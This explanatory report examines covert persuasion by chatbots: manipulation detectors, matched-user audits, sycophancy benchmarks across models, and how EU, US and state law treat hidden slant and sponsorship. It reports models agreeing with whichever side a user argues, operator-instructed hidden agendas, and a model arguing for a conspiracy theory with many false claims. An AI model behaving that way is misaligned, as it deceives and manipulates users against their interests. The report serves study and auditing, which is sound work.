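A warning could be more useful if it appeared next to the suspicious answer. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) put an animated dog beside a chat window. A separate language model checked each exchange for five manipulative tactics, including flattery and favoring a brand. When it detected one, the dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the user to reconsider.

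The researchers had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that used a manipulative tactic at ten set points. For example, it described one hotel warmly in several sentences and a cheaper, better-rated one in a single plain sentence. People without the dog followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time, while people who could dismiss the dog's warnings and continue followed it 53.7% of the time. Half of the first group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the second.

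Making people write a reply to each warning did not help further. They followed the steering 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from either group. The figure was about 60% for people who were taught about the tactics beforehand, a reduction that narrowly missed statistical significance. With 30 people in each group, the experiment can't reliably rank these methods.

The warnings changed decisions without making people report more manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never used a button for flagging manipulative messages, and people who saw warnings rated manipulation as no more common afterward. Perhaps they saw no need to flag what the warnings had already pointed out. Still, measuring only awareness would have missed the benefit to people's decisions.

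For people who could dismiss the warnings, the detector missed about one of the ten planned manipulations and raised about four alarms at other points, so roughly a third of its alarms were false. A few of these may have caught unplanned manipulation, but human reviewers found it in only 2% of the other messages they checked. Users who saw this many false alarms every day might start ignoring the warnings.

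The detector also checked for obvious tactics, one exchange at a time. Its instructions defined sycophancy as hollow flattery, so it would probably miss a chatbot that agreed in a neutral tone, like the one Sun and Wang's participants found most authentic. A gradual shift over ten messages or the omission of a relevant fact would be equally hard for such a detector to detect.

### Auditing a chatbot with matched users

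An auditor can find these problems by comparing what different users receive. Suppose an auditor wants to know how a chatbot handles the free buses from the earlier example:

1. Write a question, such as "Should the city keep its buses free?"
2. Make three versions. One begins "I support free buses", another begins "I oppose free buses", and the third gives no opinion. Everything else stays the same.
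3. Send each version many times in new conversations, because chatbots vary their answers.
4. Remove anything that reveals the user's opinion, shuffle the answers and have several people score them from −10 (strongly against free buses) to +10 (strongly for them).
5. Compare the average scores, then repeat the test with other wordings and topics.

The midpoint between supporters' and opponents' average scores estimates the chatbot's slant. Half the distance between them estimates how far it adapts to each user. If the average is +6 for supporters and −2 for opponents, the slant is (6 − 2) ÷ 2 = +2, and the adaptation is (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4.

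Here are invented results for four chatbots:

| Chatbot | Answer to supporter | Answer with no opinion given | Answer to opponent | Slant | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +2 | +1 | +2 | 1 |
| B | +6 | +2 | −2 | +2 | 4 |
| C | +4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| D | +6 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 3 |

An auditor who asked only the neutral question would think A and B were the same and would find nothing wrong with C, which gives opposite answers to people who disagree with each other. Chatbot D seems balanced to undecided users and opponents but agrees with supporters. Its neutral score doesn't match the midpoint, which shows that D adapts only to supporters and doesn't have a fixed slant of +3.

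The auditor also needs enough answers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, then 100 answers to each version give the slant and adaptation estimates a standard error of about 0.2. That is precise enough to tell these chatbots apart on this question, but not to judge them on politics in general.

Slant is harder to interpret than adaptation. If the evidence favors free buses, a fair answer might deserve a positive score, and people may disagree about where zero should be. But whatever the right answer is, it shouldn't depend on which opinion the user mentioned first. (It can reasonably depend on the user's circumstances, such as whether they own a car.)

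### What existing audits have found

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used a similar comparison on 13 models. A second language model played users who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or were undecided. In some conversations it pressed the chatbot for an opinion over five turns, and in others it argued its side without asking for one. The test covered 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, from abortion to pension reform. Another model judged which side the chatbot had taken by the end.

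The researchers labeled a model sycophantic on a topic if it sided with both the user who agreed and the one who disagreed. These are some of the results:

| Model | Sycophantic topics when asked for its opinion | Sycophantic topics when the user argued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% |
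| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% |

The median across all 13 models rose from 50% to 79% in debates, a factor of about 1.6. Only a few models showed the two- to threefold increase described in the abstract. The large differences between models are more informative, because they show that developers can build chatbots that don't give in to most users. Some models gave in even on vaccines and evolution.

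This test can't fully separate sycophancy from reasonable concessions to good arguments, because the supporter and the opponent presented different arguments. Still, a model can hardly have been right to accept both sides' conclusions about evolution. Prompts that differ only in the stated opinion avoid this problem but are less like a real debate, so an auditor would ideally use both methods.

These audits examine answers, so they can't show whether people's opinions change. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured changes in people's opinions and compared them with deliberative polls, a standard that doesn't require anyone to decide which policies are right. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced materials, discusses an issue in small groups and questions competing experts. Organizers survey the participants before and after.

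The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, either about proposals from four earlier deliberative polls or, in the control group, about travel. The 65 proposals covered taxes, voting, energy and AI. On average, opinions tended to move in the same directions as they had in the polls, which didn't happen in the control group. They found no robust differences between the models' effects on opinion.

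This is encouraging evidence that ordinary chatbot conversations can inform people. But the match is between average changes, and a chatbot could produce the same average change by misleading people. It could also move supporters and opponents further apart without changing the average. The deliberative polls reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the chatbots left it about the same (+0.03).

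Hewitt and colleagues don't recommend training models to match the polls, partly because similar results can come from very different kinds of conversation. The method also depends on expensive polls that exist for only a few issues, so it works better as an occasional check on widely used models than as a way to catch a chatbot's slant on a local election.

### What auditors can't see

Stored information about a user can make a chatbot more agreeable, as earlier sections described, but a new test account has no history. An auditor using one could therefore find little adaptation in a chatbot that adapts a great deal to people who have used it for a year. Stating an opinion in the prompt only partly imitates that history, because the chatbot may have stored details about a user's job, worries and politics from hundreds of conversations and may use them without mentioning it.

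Auditors could give test accounts an invented history, but they would have to guess which details matter. Volunteers could instead ask the audit questions from their own accounts, first with the chatbot's memory on and then with it off, and share only the scores. These tests would be closer to real use, but volunteers may differ from other users, and even the chatbot's answers could reveal private information. Developers can run such tests on a much larger scale, but the public would have to trust the developers' account of the results.

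Audits can also miss slant that appears rarely. The assistant that promoted views on universal basic income mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of its conversations. An auditor who held 100 typical conversations would have seen three or four mentions, each of which might have looked like an ordinary comment. Testing the underlying model wouldn't have revealed the hidden goal, which was in the operator's system prompt. Auditors have to test the finished product to find instructions like this, and test it again when the operator changes it.

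### Rules that developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to steer users toward the models' own agenda. It said that selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints could be forms of steering, so a model can break the rule without saying anything false.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude rules out hidden agendas and manipulation. It allows Claude to influence people by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. On contested political topics, Claude should by default give balanced information and generally keep its opinions to itself. Businesses can change some of these defaults, for example to build a debate practice tool, but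 they can't have Claude manipulate users against the users' own interests.

The companies also test for political bias in different ways. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test with about 500 questions, some worded neutrally and others in politically charged terms. It measured five problems, including one-sided coverage, opinions presented as the model's own and answers that amplified a user's political language. The following month, Anthropic published a test of whether a model helps both sides equally well, using 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. Both companies used their own models to grade the answers.

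Anthropic's pairs resemble the matched prompts above, but a chatbot without a stable stance could still treat both sides equally by enthusiastically agreeing with everyone. Anthropic's test partly addresses this by also scoring whether answers acknowledge opposing views. OpenAI's check for amplified language targets the problem more directly, but it could miss a chatbot that adopts a user's opinion in mild language.

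A published rule also doesn't show what a model will do when an operator tells it to mislead. In the study by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for a conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to, and about 41% of its claims were false. GPT-5.2 complied 21% of the time, and under 4% of its claims were false. Written rules need tests like this one, in which the operator asks for something the rules should forbid.

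### Requiring accurate claims

A developer could require a model to say only what is true, whoever gives the instructions. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, such a rule made GPT-4o about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but barely less effective at debunking them. In conversations where the model failed to argue for a theory as instructed, it often argued against it while presenting accurate facts, and belief fell by 14 points.

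But accurate claims can still mislead, and fact-checkers can miss this because they usually judge each claim separately. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations under this rule, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by about 5 points. The two earlier answers about free buses would also pass a fact-check, despite what they leave out.

Reviewers also find it hard to identify statements that are true but misleading. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people and language models tried to persuade others to choose wrong answers. Judges labeling the conversations agreed less about which true statements were misleading than about any other category, scoring around 0.4 on scales where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer can't easily train a model to avoid misleading statements if its own reviewers can't consistently recognize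 them.

On the other hand, only 1.4% of the conversations in that study contained misleading statements without any false ones, so a ban on falsehoods would have affected nearly all the conversations with misleading statements. But the persuaders were free to lie, and they might have used more misleading truths if lying had been banned.

Detecting an omission requires knowing what a fair answer would include. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how models distort factual material, uses scenarios with sets of evidence that the researchers had reviewed, so they can see which facts a model selects and how it frames them. This is practical for a test with a limited number of questions, but nobody can prepare such evidence for everything people ask a chatbot.

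### Whether chatbots should be neutral

Both companies' rules assume that balance is a sensible goal. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no chatbot can be completely neutral, because bias can enter through its training data, its design and the way people use it. Even choosing which views to mention favors some of them. The paper still argues that neutrality is worth approximating and proposes eight methods for doing so, which apply to individual answers, whole systems or the range of AI systems available to the public.

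These levels can lead to quite different policies. An answer about rent control might present several reasonable positions. Or a society might accept chatbots with different leanings, as long as people could choose among them as they choose newspapers.

Balance on every question would be a mistake. A chatbot that gave equal space to both sides of whether the Earth is flat would mislead people about the evidence. Developers therefore have to decide which questions are open, and that decision can be as political as the answers. Some questions have both a factual and a moral part. A chatbot can state plainly what most economists expect rent control to do to the supply of housing, and let users decide how much they value protection for current tenants.

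The results for Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot suggest that refusing to give an opinion doesn't solve the problem either. Users may trust such a chatbot more because it seems to have no opinion, which makes any slant in its choice of facts harder to notice.

Alternatively, a chatbot could disclose its stance. Even if its answers were no fairer, users could then discount its arguments, look for a second opinion or choose a different chatbot. But people might choose chatbots that share their politics, and the economics experiment suggests that they would resist accurate corrections from those that don't. In the study by Orchinik and Rand, telling people which side a chatbot would argue protected them no better than a general warning.

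The disclosure in that study was about an instruction to persuade. A chatbot that says it leans toward one side and then tries to be fair is a different case, and its disclosure would be accurate only if it kept to its stated position. Many of the models that Nogueira and colleagues tested would have trouble doing so, because their stance in a debate depended on which side the user was arguing.

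## The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025. It covers a small part of covert persuasion, because it applies only when the influence changes what someone decides and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, which work outside conscious awareness. The European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

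The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, are the most detailed official account of what the ban means. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes on its page *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines aren't binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

### The elements of the ban

The ban applies to companies that put an AI system on the market and to those that use one professionally. Both the maker of a chatbot and a shop that builds an assistant on it can therefore break the law. The remaining elements are:

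1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

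An authority has to establish all of these, along with a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behavior and from that behavior to the harm.

The Act doesn't define the techniques. Most of the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, have little to do with text. But the list also includes misdirection, or drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. Read broadly, this could cover a chatbot that praises one hotel at length so that users overlook a better one, although it would be a stretch to call readable text subliminal.

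Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission doesn't require that a person intended the manipulation. The ban could apply even if a model learned to manipulate from its training data, or because training on human ratings rewarded it. This matters for stance adaptation, which can develop unintentionally. However, the Commission excludes manipulative behavior that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate steps against likely harms. It gives no clear test for distinguishing a learned tendency from an incidental one.

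Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information that is meant to deceive people or has that effect. A chatbot's ordinary mistakes may not count as deceptive, particularly if its provider has warned users about them and added safeguards. The Commission is stricter about chatbots used in sensitive areas such as health and elections.

True statements are harder to classify. To explain what distorting behavior means, the Commission cites a consumer case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that accurate information can mislead through how it is presented. So the two earlier answers about free buses wouldn't be exempt from the ban just because their figures were right.

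According to *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't control or resist.

The second element covers either the objective or the effect of distorting behavior, so a company can break the ban without meaning to distort anyone's behavior. An authority can also act before any distortion occurs if there is good evidence that the system can cause it. The influence has to be substantial, which the European Commission normally judges by the average member of the affected group. When a system tailors its influence to each person, authorities can look at specific individuals instead. This exception is sensible because an average can hide large individual changes.

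The ban protects people's decisions more than their opinions. The Commission treats interference with how people form beliefs as part of an impaired decision, but the text still requires that people take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Coming to think better of a policy probably isn't a decision, unlike voting, donating or buying something. Most of the laboratory experiments on slanted chatbots measured attitudes, so their results wouldn't be enough to prove a violation.

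The Act doesn't define significant harm either. The Commission mentions physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Encouraging self-harm clearly qualifies, while bruises or temporary discomfort usually don't. Under Recital 29, harms can build up over time, which could help establish significant harm when a chatbot influences someone over months.

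### Lawful persuasion

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which the ban does not cover. Persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it is open about its objectives, provides relevant and accurate information, and leaves people free to evaluate that information. Manipulation usually relies on covert techniques and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. For example, the Commission regards an AI system as manipulative if it secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

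By this standard, most covert persuasion is closer to manipulation, however good its arguments are.

Users' consent can affect whether the ban applies. The Commission would accept a language app that used subliminal techniques to speed up learning if it worked transparently and its users had freely agreed.

The Commission describes persuasion as aligning the interests of both sides. That description is hard to apply to politics, because a campaign can argue honestly for a tax that would leave some of its listeners worse off. Openness is a better test in such cases, because it doesn't require an authority to decide which policy is good for a voter.

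Article 5 doesn't ban manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. The Commission's example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Any discomfort is temporary, and the health benefits outweigh it. Under Recital 29, common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising don't in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

### Three chatbots under the ban

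The table and discussion below are an analysis of how the elements would probably apply to three kinds of chatbot. They don't describe decisions by courts or regulators.

| Element | Neutral tone, adapts to each user | Hidden political slant | Undisclosed sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Likely if instructed, uncertain if learned in training | Likely if deliberate | Likely |
| Objective or effect of distorting behavior | Uncertain | Objective likely, effect often small | Likely |
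| Impaired ability to decide | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Different decision | Usually fails | Possible but hard to prove | Likely |
| Significant harm | Usually fails | Usually fails | Depends on what it sells |

A chatbot might move toward each user's opinion in a neutral tone. If its operator had instructed it to support even uninformed opinions, as Sun and Wang did, an authority could reasonably call the technique manipulative. If the chatbot had learned to agree from users' ratings, its developer could argue that the behavior was incidental and point to its own efforts to reduce sycophancy.

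The bigger obstacle to applying the ban is that the manipulation must lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Someone who distrusts driverless cars and avoids them after a chatbot agrees with them would probably have avoided them anyway. The ban is poorly suited to this kind of reinforcement, which can make people more certain without changing what they do.

The case is stronger if the user was undecided. Suppose a patient wonders whether to stop taking a medicine, the chatbot supports the idea, and the patient stops and becomes seriously ill. The chatbot has contributed to both a different decision and significant harm. The Commission gives a similar example of a wellness chatbot that encourages some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. It considers such a chatbot illegal even if the provider didn't intend the result, unless the provider took appropriate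 measures to prevent it.

A company that secretly tells its chatbot to favor one party would probably meet the first element, though it could defend itself by showing that its answers were accurate and reasonably complete. A slant from training data would be harder to call purposeful. Voting is clearly a decision, but proving a substantial effect on it could be difficult. The stealth assistant in the basic income experiment had no clear effect on a hypothetical vote, though a chatbot that answers a direct question about an unfamiliar candidate might have a larger one.

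Even a large effect on votes would probably not meet the ban's harm requirement, because a person who votes for a different candidate doesn't suffer an obvious physical, psychological or financial injury. *Recital 28* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes manipulative AI as contrary to the EU's values, including democracy. The European Commission accepts that harm to society can add to harm to individuals. But it doesn't list damage to an election among the main types of harm, so an authority that relied on such damage alone would be using a reading that the Act may not support.

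A political chatbot would be more likely to fall under the ban if it encouraged violence. When discussing a related ban on exploiting vulnerable people, the Commission describes a chatbot that uses migrants' discontent to push them toward extremist views and violence.

Undisclosed sponsorship fits the ban best, because its purpose is to change a decision and the seller profits from hiding it. The bookstore chatbot that concealed its sales goal changed what people chose, but choosing the wrong novel does not cause the significant harm that the ban requires. If the same chatbot steered a retired person's savings into a far too risky investment, it could meet every element of the ban.

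The ban probably does not cover small losses spread across many people. Suppose a travel chatbot gets a million customers to pay €20 too much each, €20 million in total. The Commission considers the number of people affected when judging significance, but it also states that the effects on individuals should be material and significant in each case. A €20 loss probably falls short of that, although the chatbot would still have to obey consumer law.

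### The dispute over significant harm

Legal scholars objected to the harm requirement before the Act became law. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that harm from manipulation can accumulate without any single event crossing a threshold of seriousness, which makes it hard to prove. The draft covered only physical and psychological harm. The final version also covers financial harm and recognizes that harm can accumulate, which partly answers their criticism. It still does not cover people manipulated into decisions that do them no measurable damage.

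This omission matters if the ban is meant to protect people's autonomy, which the Commission gives as part of the rationale, along with well-being. A voter whose chatbot secretly worked for a candidate has lost some control over their choice, even if they are no worse off.

The usual objection to a lower threshold is that it would cover ordinary persuasion. A furniture store's chatbot might praise the store's sofas without mentioning that a competitor's are cheaper, and a charity's chatbot might tell a sad story before asking for money. Without a harm requirement, the legality of both could depend on how terms such as "appreciably impair" are interpreted. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) called for clearer definitions of the draft's vague terms. The heavy fines make this uncertainty riskier for companies, and the European Commission cites the fines as a reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

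This reply is persuasive about vague laws, but it doesn't show that only a harm threshold can protect ordinary persuasion. EU consumer law has no such threshold, as the Commission acknowledges, yet advertising is still legal. The law prohibits practices that are misleading or aggressive and likely to change a purchase. Extending that approach to politics would be riskier, because officials would have to judge whether a chatbot's account of a political issue was misleading.

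The EU can also ban an AI practice without requiring proof of significant harm in each case. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It left the ban on manipulation unchanged. Banning a practice without proof of harm wouldn't transfer well to chatbots' answers, because an authority can recognize a sexual image much more easily than a misleading selection of facts.

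A narrower option would be to require companies to disclose any instruction or payment to promote a product, party or policy. Authorities could enforce this by examining prompts and contracts, without measuring harm or deciding which opinions were correct. The requirement would do little about slant or sycophancy that a model learned in training, because there would be no instruction or payment to disclose.

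### The duty to say that a chatbot is an AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces, already requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply when this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a phrase the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes from the Act.

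This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The July amendments postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that they did not change the substance of the transparency rules. The European Union allowed extra time only for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, which systems already on the market before August 2 had to meet by December 2.

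The Commission expects labels on chatbots to reduce the risk of deception and of harmful effects on people's opinions. This seems reasonable for a bot that poses as a person on a dating site or in a political forum, but optimistic for the three chatbots above, because Article 50(1) doesn't require a company to reveal a sponsor, a political instruction or the fact that a chatbot gives other people different answers.

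The European Commission notes that deceptive techniques can still distort people's behavior when a notice is present, and that such cases could fall under Article 5 if they meet all the other conditions. A company therefore can't avoid the ban just by displaying the words "I am an AI", but the requirement of significant harm still applies.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess. The others are cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

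The code defines the risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It singles out long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Developers who sign it must test for the risk, set an acceptable level in advance, and reduce the risk if a model exceeds that level.

The code's section on manipulation fits covert persuasion more closely than Article 5 does in one respect, because it covers beliefs and doesn't depend on harm to a particular person. A hidden political slant in a popular chatbot is much easier to describe as a risk to a large population than as an injury to one voter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers manipulation, and Meta declined to sign.

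The code is a weaker safeguard against how businesses use a model. A developer can test how persuasive a model is before release, but it can't test every system prompt that a store or campaign will later write. The code might also allow a model to mildly agree with each user, since such agreement follows no strategy and targets no particular population.

Signing a code of practice also has limited legal effect. According to the European Union, these codes don't create a presumption that a company has complied with the law, although developers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

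### Consumer law and political advertising

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is a more practical tool against undisclosed sponsors. It prohibits misleading and aggressive business practices, including those that use AI. As the European Commission explains, an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it caused anyone significant harm. The travel chatbot that cost each customer €20 could therefore break this law even if Article 5 did not prohibit it.

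The directive also treats hiding a commercial purpose as misleading when the purpose isn't clear from the context and the omission is likely to influence a purchase. It has an outright ban on undisclosed payments for higher placement in search results. Lawyers could argue about whether a chatbot's recommendation is a search result, but a company that concealed a payment would have trouble defending itself under the general rule against hiding a commercial purpose.

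Consumer law does much less about political slant, because a vote isn't a purchase. One possible exception is a company that sells subscriptions to a chatbot it advertises as impartial while secretly instructing it to favor a political party. Its customers could complain that it misled them about the product, though that complaint wouldn't cover any influence on their votes.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, is more relevant to political messages. It requires political ads to be identifiable and to come with information about any targeting, including the use of AI. Targeting people online requires their explicit consent, and the regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or religion. A chatbot that used a person's past political conversations to tailor a party's ads to them would probably break this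 ban.

If a party paid a company to make its chatbot favor a candidate, the chatbot's answers would probably count as political advertising. It is less clear whether the regulation would apply to a company that slanted its chatbot for its own reasons. The regulation can cover unpaid messages designed to influence a vote, but it isn't meant to restrict people's own political opinions, and a slant that came from training data wasn't designed to influence anything. When campaigns write web pages for chatbots, a chatbot may also repeat the claims without identifying the sponsor, even if the original page does.

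The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of the gaps in consumer law. The Commission has been considering rules on manipulative interface design, addictive features and unfair personalization. Its work program scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. As of December 2026, the plan has no legal force, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to agree on a text. Companies would probably get time to adapt before it applied.

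### Enforcement

Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2, 2025. About six months later, none had announced action under Article 5, according to another article in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series. The article describes responsibility for enforcement as highly scattered, with several authorities in some countries handling different bans.

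The July 2026 amendments centralize part of this work. They give the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. The office is also solely responsible for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A retailer that builds a shopping assistant on another company's model generally remains under national supervision.

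The AI Office can order companies to give it access to their systems, explain how they work and preserve documents. These powers are particularly useful against covert persuasion, since a system prompt can reveal an aim that thousands of ordinary conversations might not. The office can investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint. National authorities can also ask it to look into a case, and it has four months to tell them whether it will act.

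Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, but users rarely have such grounds when a chatbot's persuasion is well hidden. So regulators will probably depend on whistleblowers and on audits that compare the answers different users receive.

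## Law in the United States and China

The United States has no general ban on manipulative AI like the EU's. It relies mainly on laws against deceiving customers, and a company can often avoid liability under them by disclosing what it is doing. Several states have passed rules for companion chatbots, mostly to prevent suicide and protect children. China's rules deal with emotional manipulation more directly, but the Chinese government also controls what chatbots may say about politics.

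### What the Federal Trade Commission would have to show

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, would have to show three things about a chatbot that a company presented as neutral:

1. The company claimed, openly or by implication, that the chatbot was neutral, or it left out something important.
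2. The claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect consumers' decisions about the product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company deceived any particular consumer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out. It also doesn't have to prove that anyone's opinions changed or that anyone suffered significant harm, so Section 5 avoids some of the hardest parts of the EU's ban.

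The clearest case would be a company that advertised its chatbot as politically impartial while instructing it in the system prompt to favor one party. The claim would be explicit, and the prompt would show it was false. Undisclosed sponsorship also fits Section 5 fairly well, because the FTC has long considered it deceptive to disguise advertising as something else. Its staff warned in 2023 that people should know when a chatbot is steering them to a product because of a commercial relationship.

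A store's own assistant is harder to judge. Customers probably expect a bookstore's chatbot to try to sell them books, but they may not expect it to play down the book that suits them best because a publisher has paid the store to promote another.

The FTC could also call a practice unfair instead of deceptive. It would then have to show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Users can't easily avoid a slant they don't know about, but substantial injury usually means lost money or damage to health, and a changed opinion rarely qualifies.

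### The proposal on hidden objectives

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July, would apply Section 5 to companies that steer a chatbot's answers toward undisclosed objectives. This comes close to treating covert persuasion as deception in itself.

According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the FTC reasons that companies have led people to expect accurate and objective answers, through their marketing and by selling chatbots as tools for solving problems and finding information. A company that designs its chatbot to pursue other goals without telling users may therefore be deceiving them. Mistakes from the technology's limits generally don't raise the same concern. A company can protect itself with a disclosure, but not one buried in its terms of service.

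The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal, and the comment period ended on July 31. The FTC doesn't appear to have issued a final version. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency intends to enforce the law, and courts could disagree with it.

Sayyed (2026), a former FTC official, argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that the proposal assumes too much. He considers slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" mostly puffery, vague praise that consumers don't take literally. He says the FTC would need surveys or similar evidence of how people understand each company's claims to find a specific promise of neutrality in them.

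The FTC's main evidence is that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on chatbots, but not that they expect chatbots to aim only for accuracy. They may well expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against safety, tone and the law.

Some experiments in earlier sections could help fill this gap. Most users of the slanted autocomplete assistant thought its suggestions were balanced, but that doesn't show that a company's advertising led them to expect balance. The bookstore experiment is better evidence that sponsorship is material, because some participants gave up their book once they learned which books were sponsored.

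Sayyed also objects that many questions, such as those about a marriage, have no single accurate answer from which a company could deviate. Sayyed would limit enforcement to claims that someone can check, such as whether a chatbot followed a stated constraint or used the sources its maker named. This limit seems sensible because an investigator can check a system prompt more easily than the balance of an answer.

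The proposal fits a hidden slant better than stance adaptation. The FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from technical error, and a chatbot that has learned to agree with its users doesn't clearly belong to either category. OpenAI didn't intend to make GPT-4o sycophantic, for example. The FTC could more easily pursue a company that discovered such a problem and kept advertising its chatbot as objective, because it could show that the company knew the claim was misleading.

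The FTC's other inquiries in 2026 have had less to do with persuasion. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency is investigating possible consumer protection violations at both companies. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that it has requested marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy, and has demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The marketing materials could reveal misleading claims about neutrality, but the FTC has not publicly suggested that it is investigating slanted answers.

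### State laws on bots and companions

California's SB 1001, in force since July 2019, is the oldest of the state laws and the only one discussed here that mentions voting. It prohibits using a bot to communicate with people in California with the intent to mislead them about whether it is a bot. The ban applies only if the operator is also trying to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators can comply by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot. An assistant that everyone knows to be an AI could therefore secretly favor a candidate without breaking this law.

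Newer laws mostly cover companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a personal relationship with a user. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes how the laws of California, Oregon and Washington differ. New York has a similar law, which requires reminders every three hours (MultiState, *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026*, 2026). All four laws exempt many customer service and business tools.

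| Law and effective date | Who is covered | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law, November 2025 | Operators of AI designed to simulate an ongoing human-like relationship | Notice that it isn't human, repeated every three hours; a plan for responding to suicidal users | Manipulation, slant and sponsors |
| California SB 243, January 2026 | Operators of human-like chatbots that can meet social needs | Notice if people could mistake it for a human; a suicide protocol; break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors | Tactics to keep people talking, slant and sponsors |
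| Oregon SB 1546, January 2027 | Operators of AI that remembers users, raises emotional topics unprompted and discusses personal matters | Similar notice and protocol; for minors, no rewards or affirmations designed to maximize engagement | Manipulation of adults, slant and sponsors |
| Washington HB 2225, January 2027 | Operators of human-like chatbots that can sustain a relationship | Notice to everyone, at least hourly for minors; a suicide protocol; for minors, no manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship | Manipulation of adults, slant and most sponsorship |

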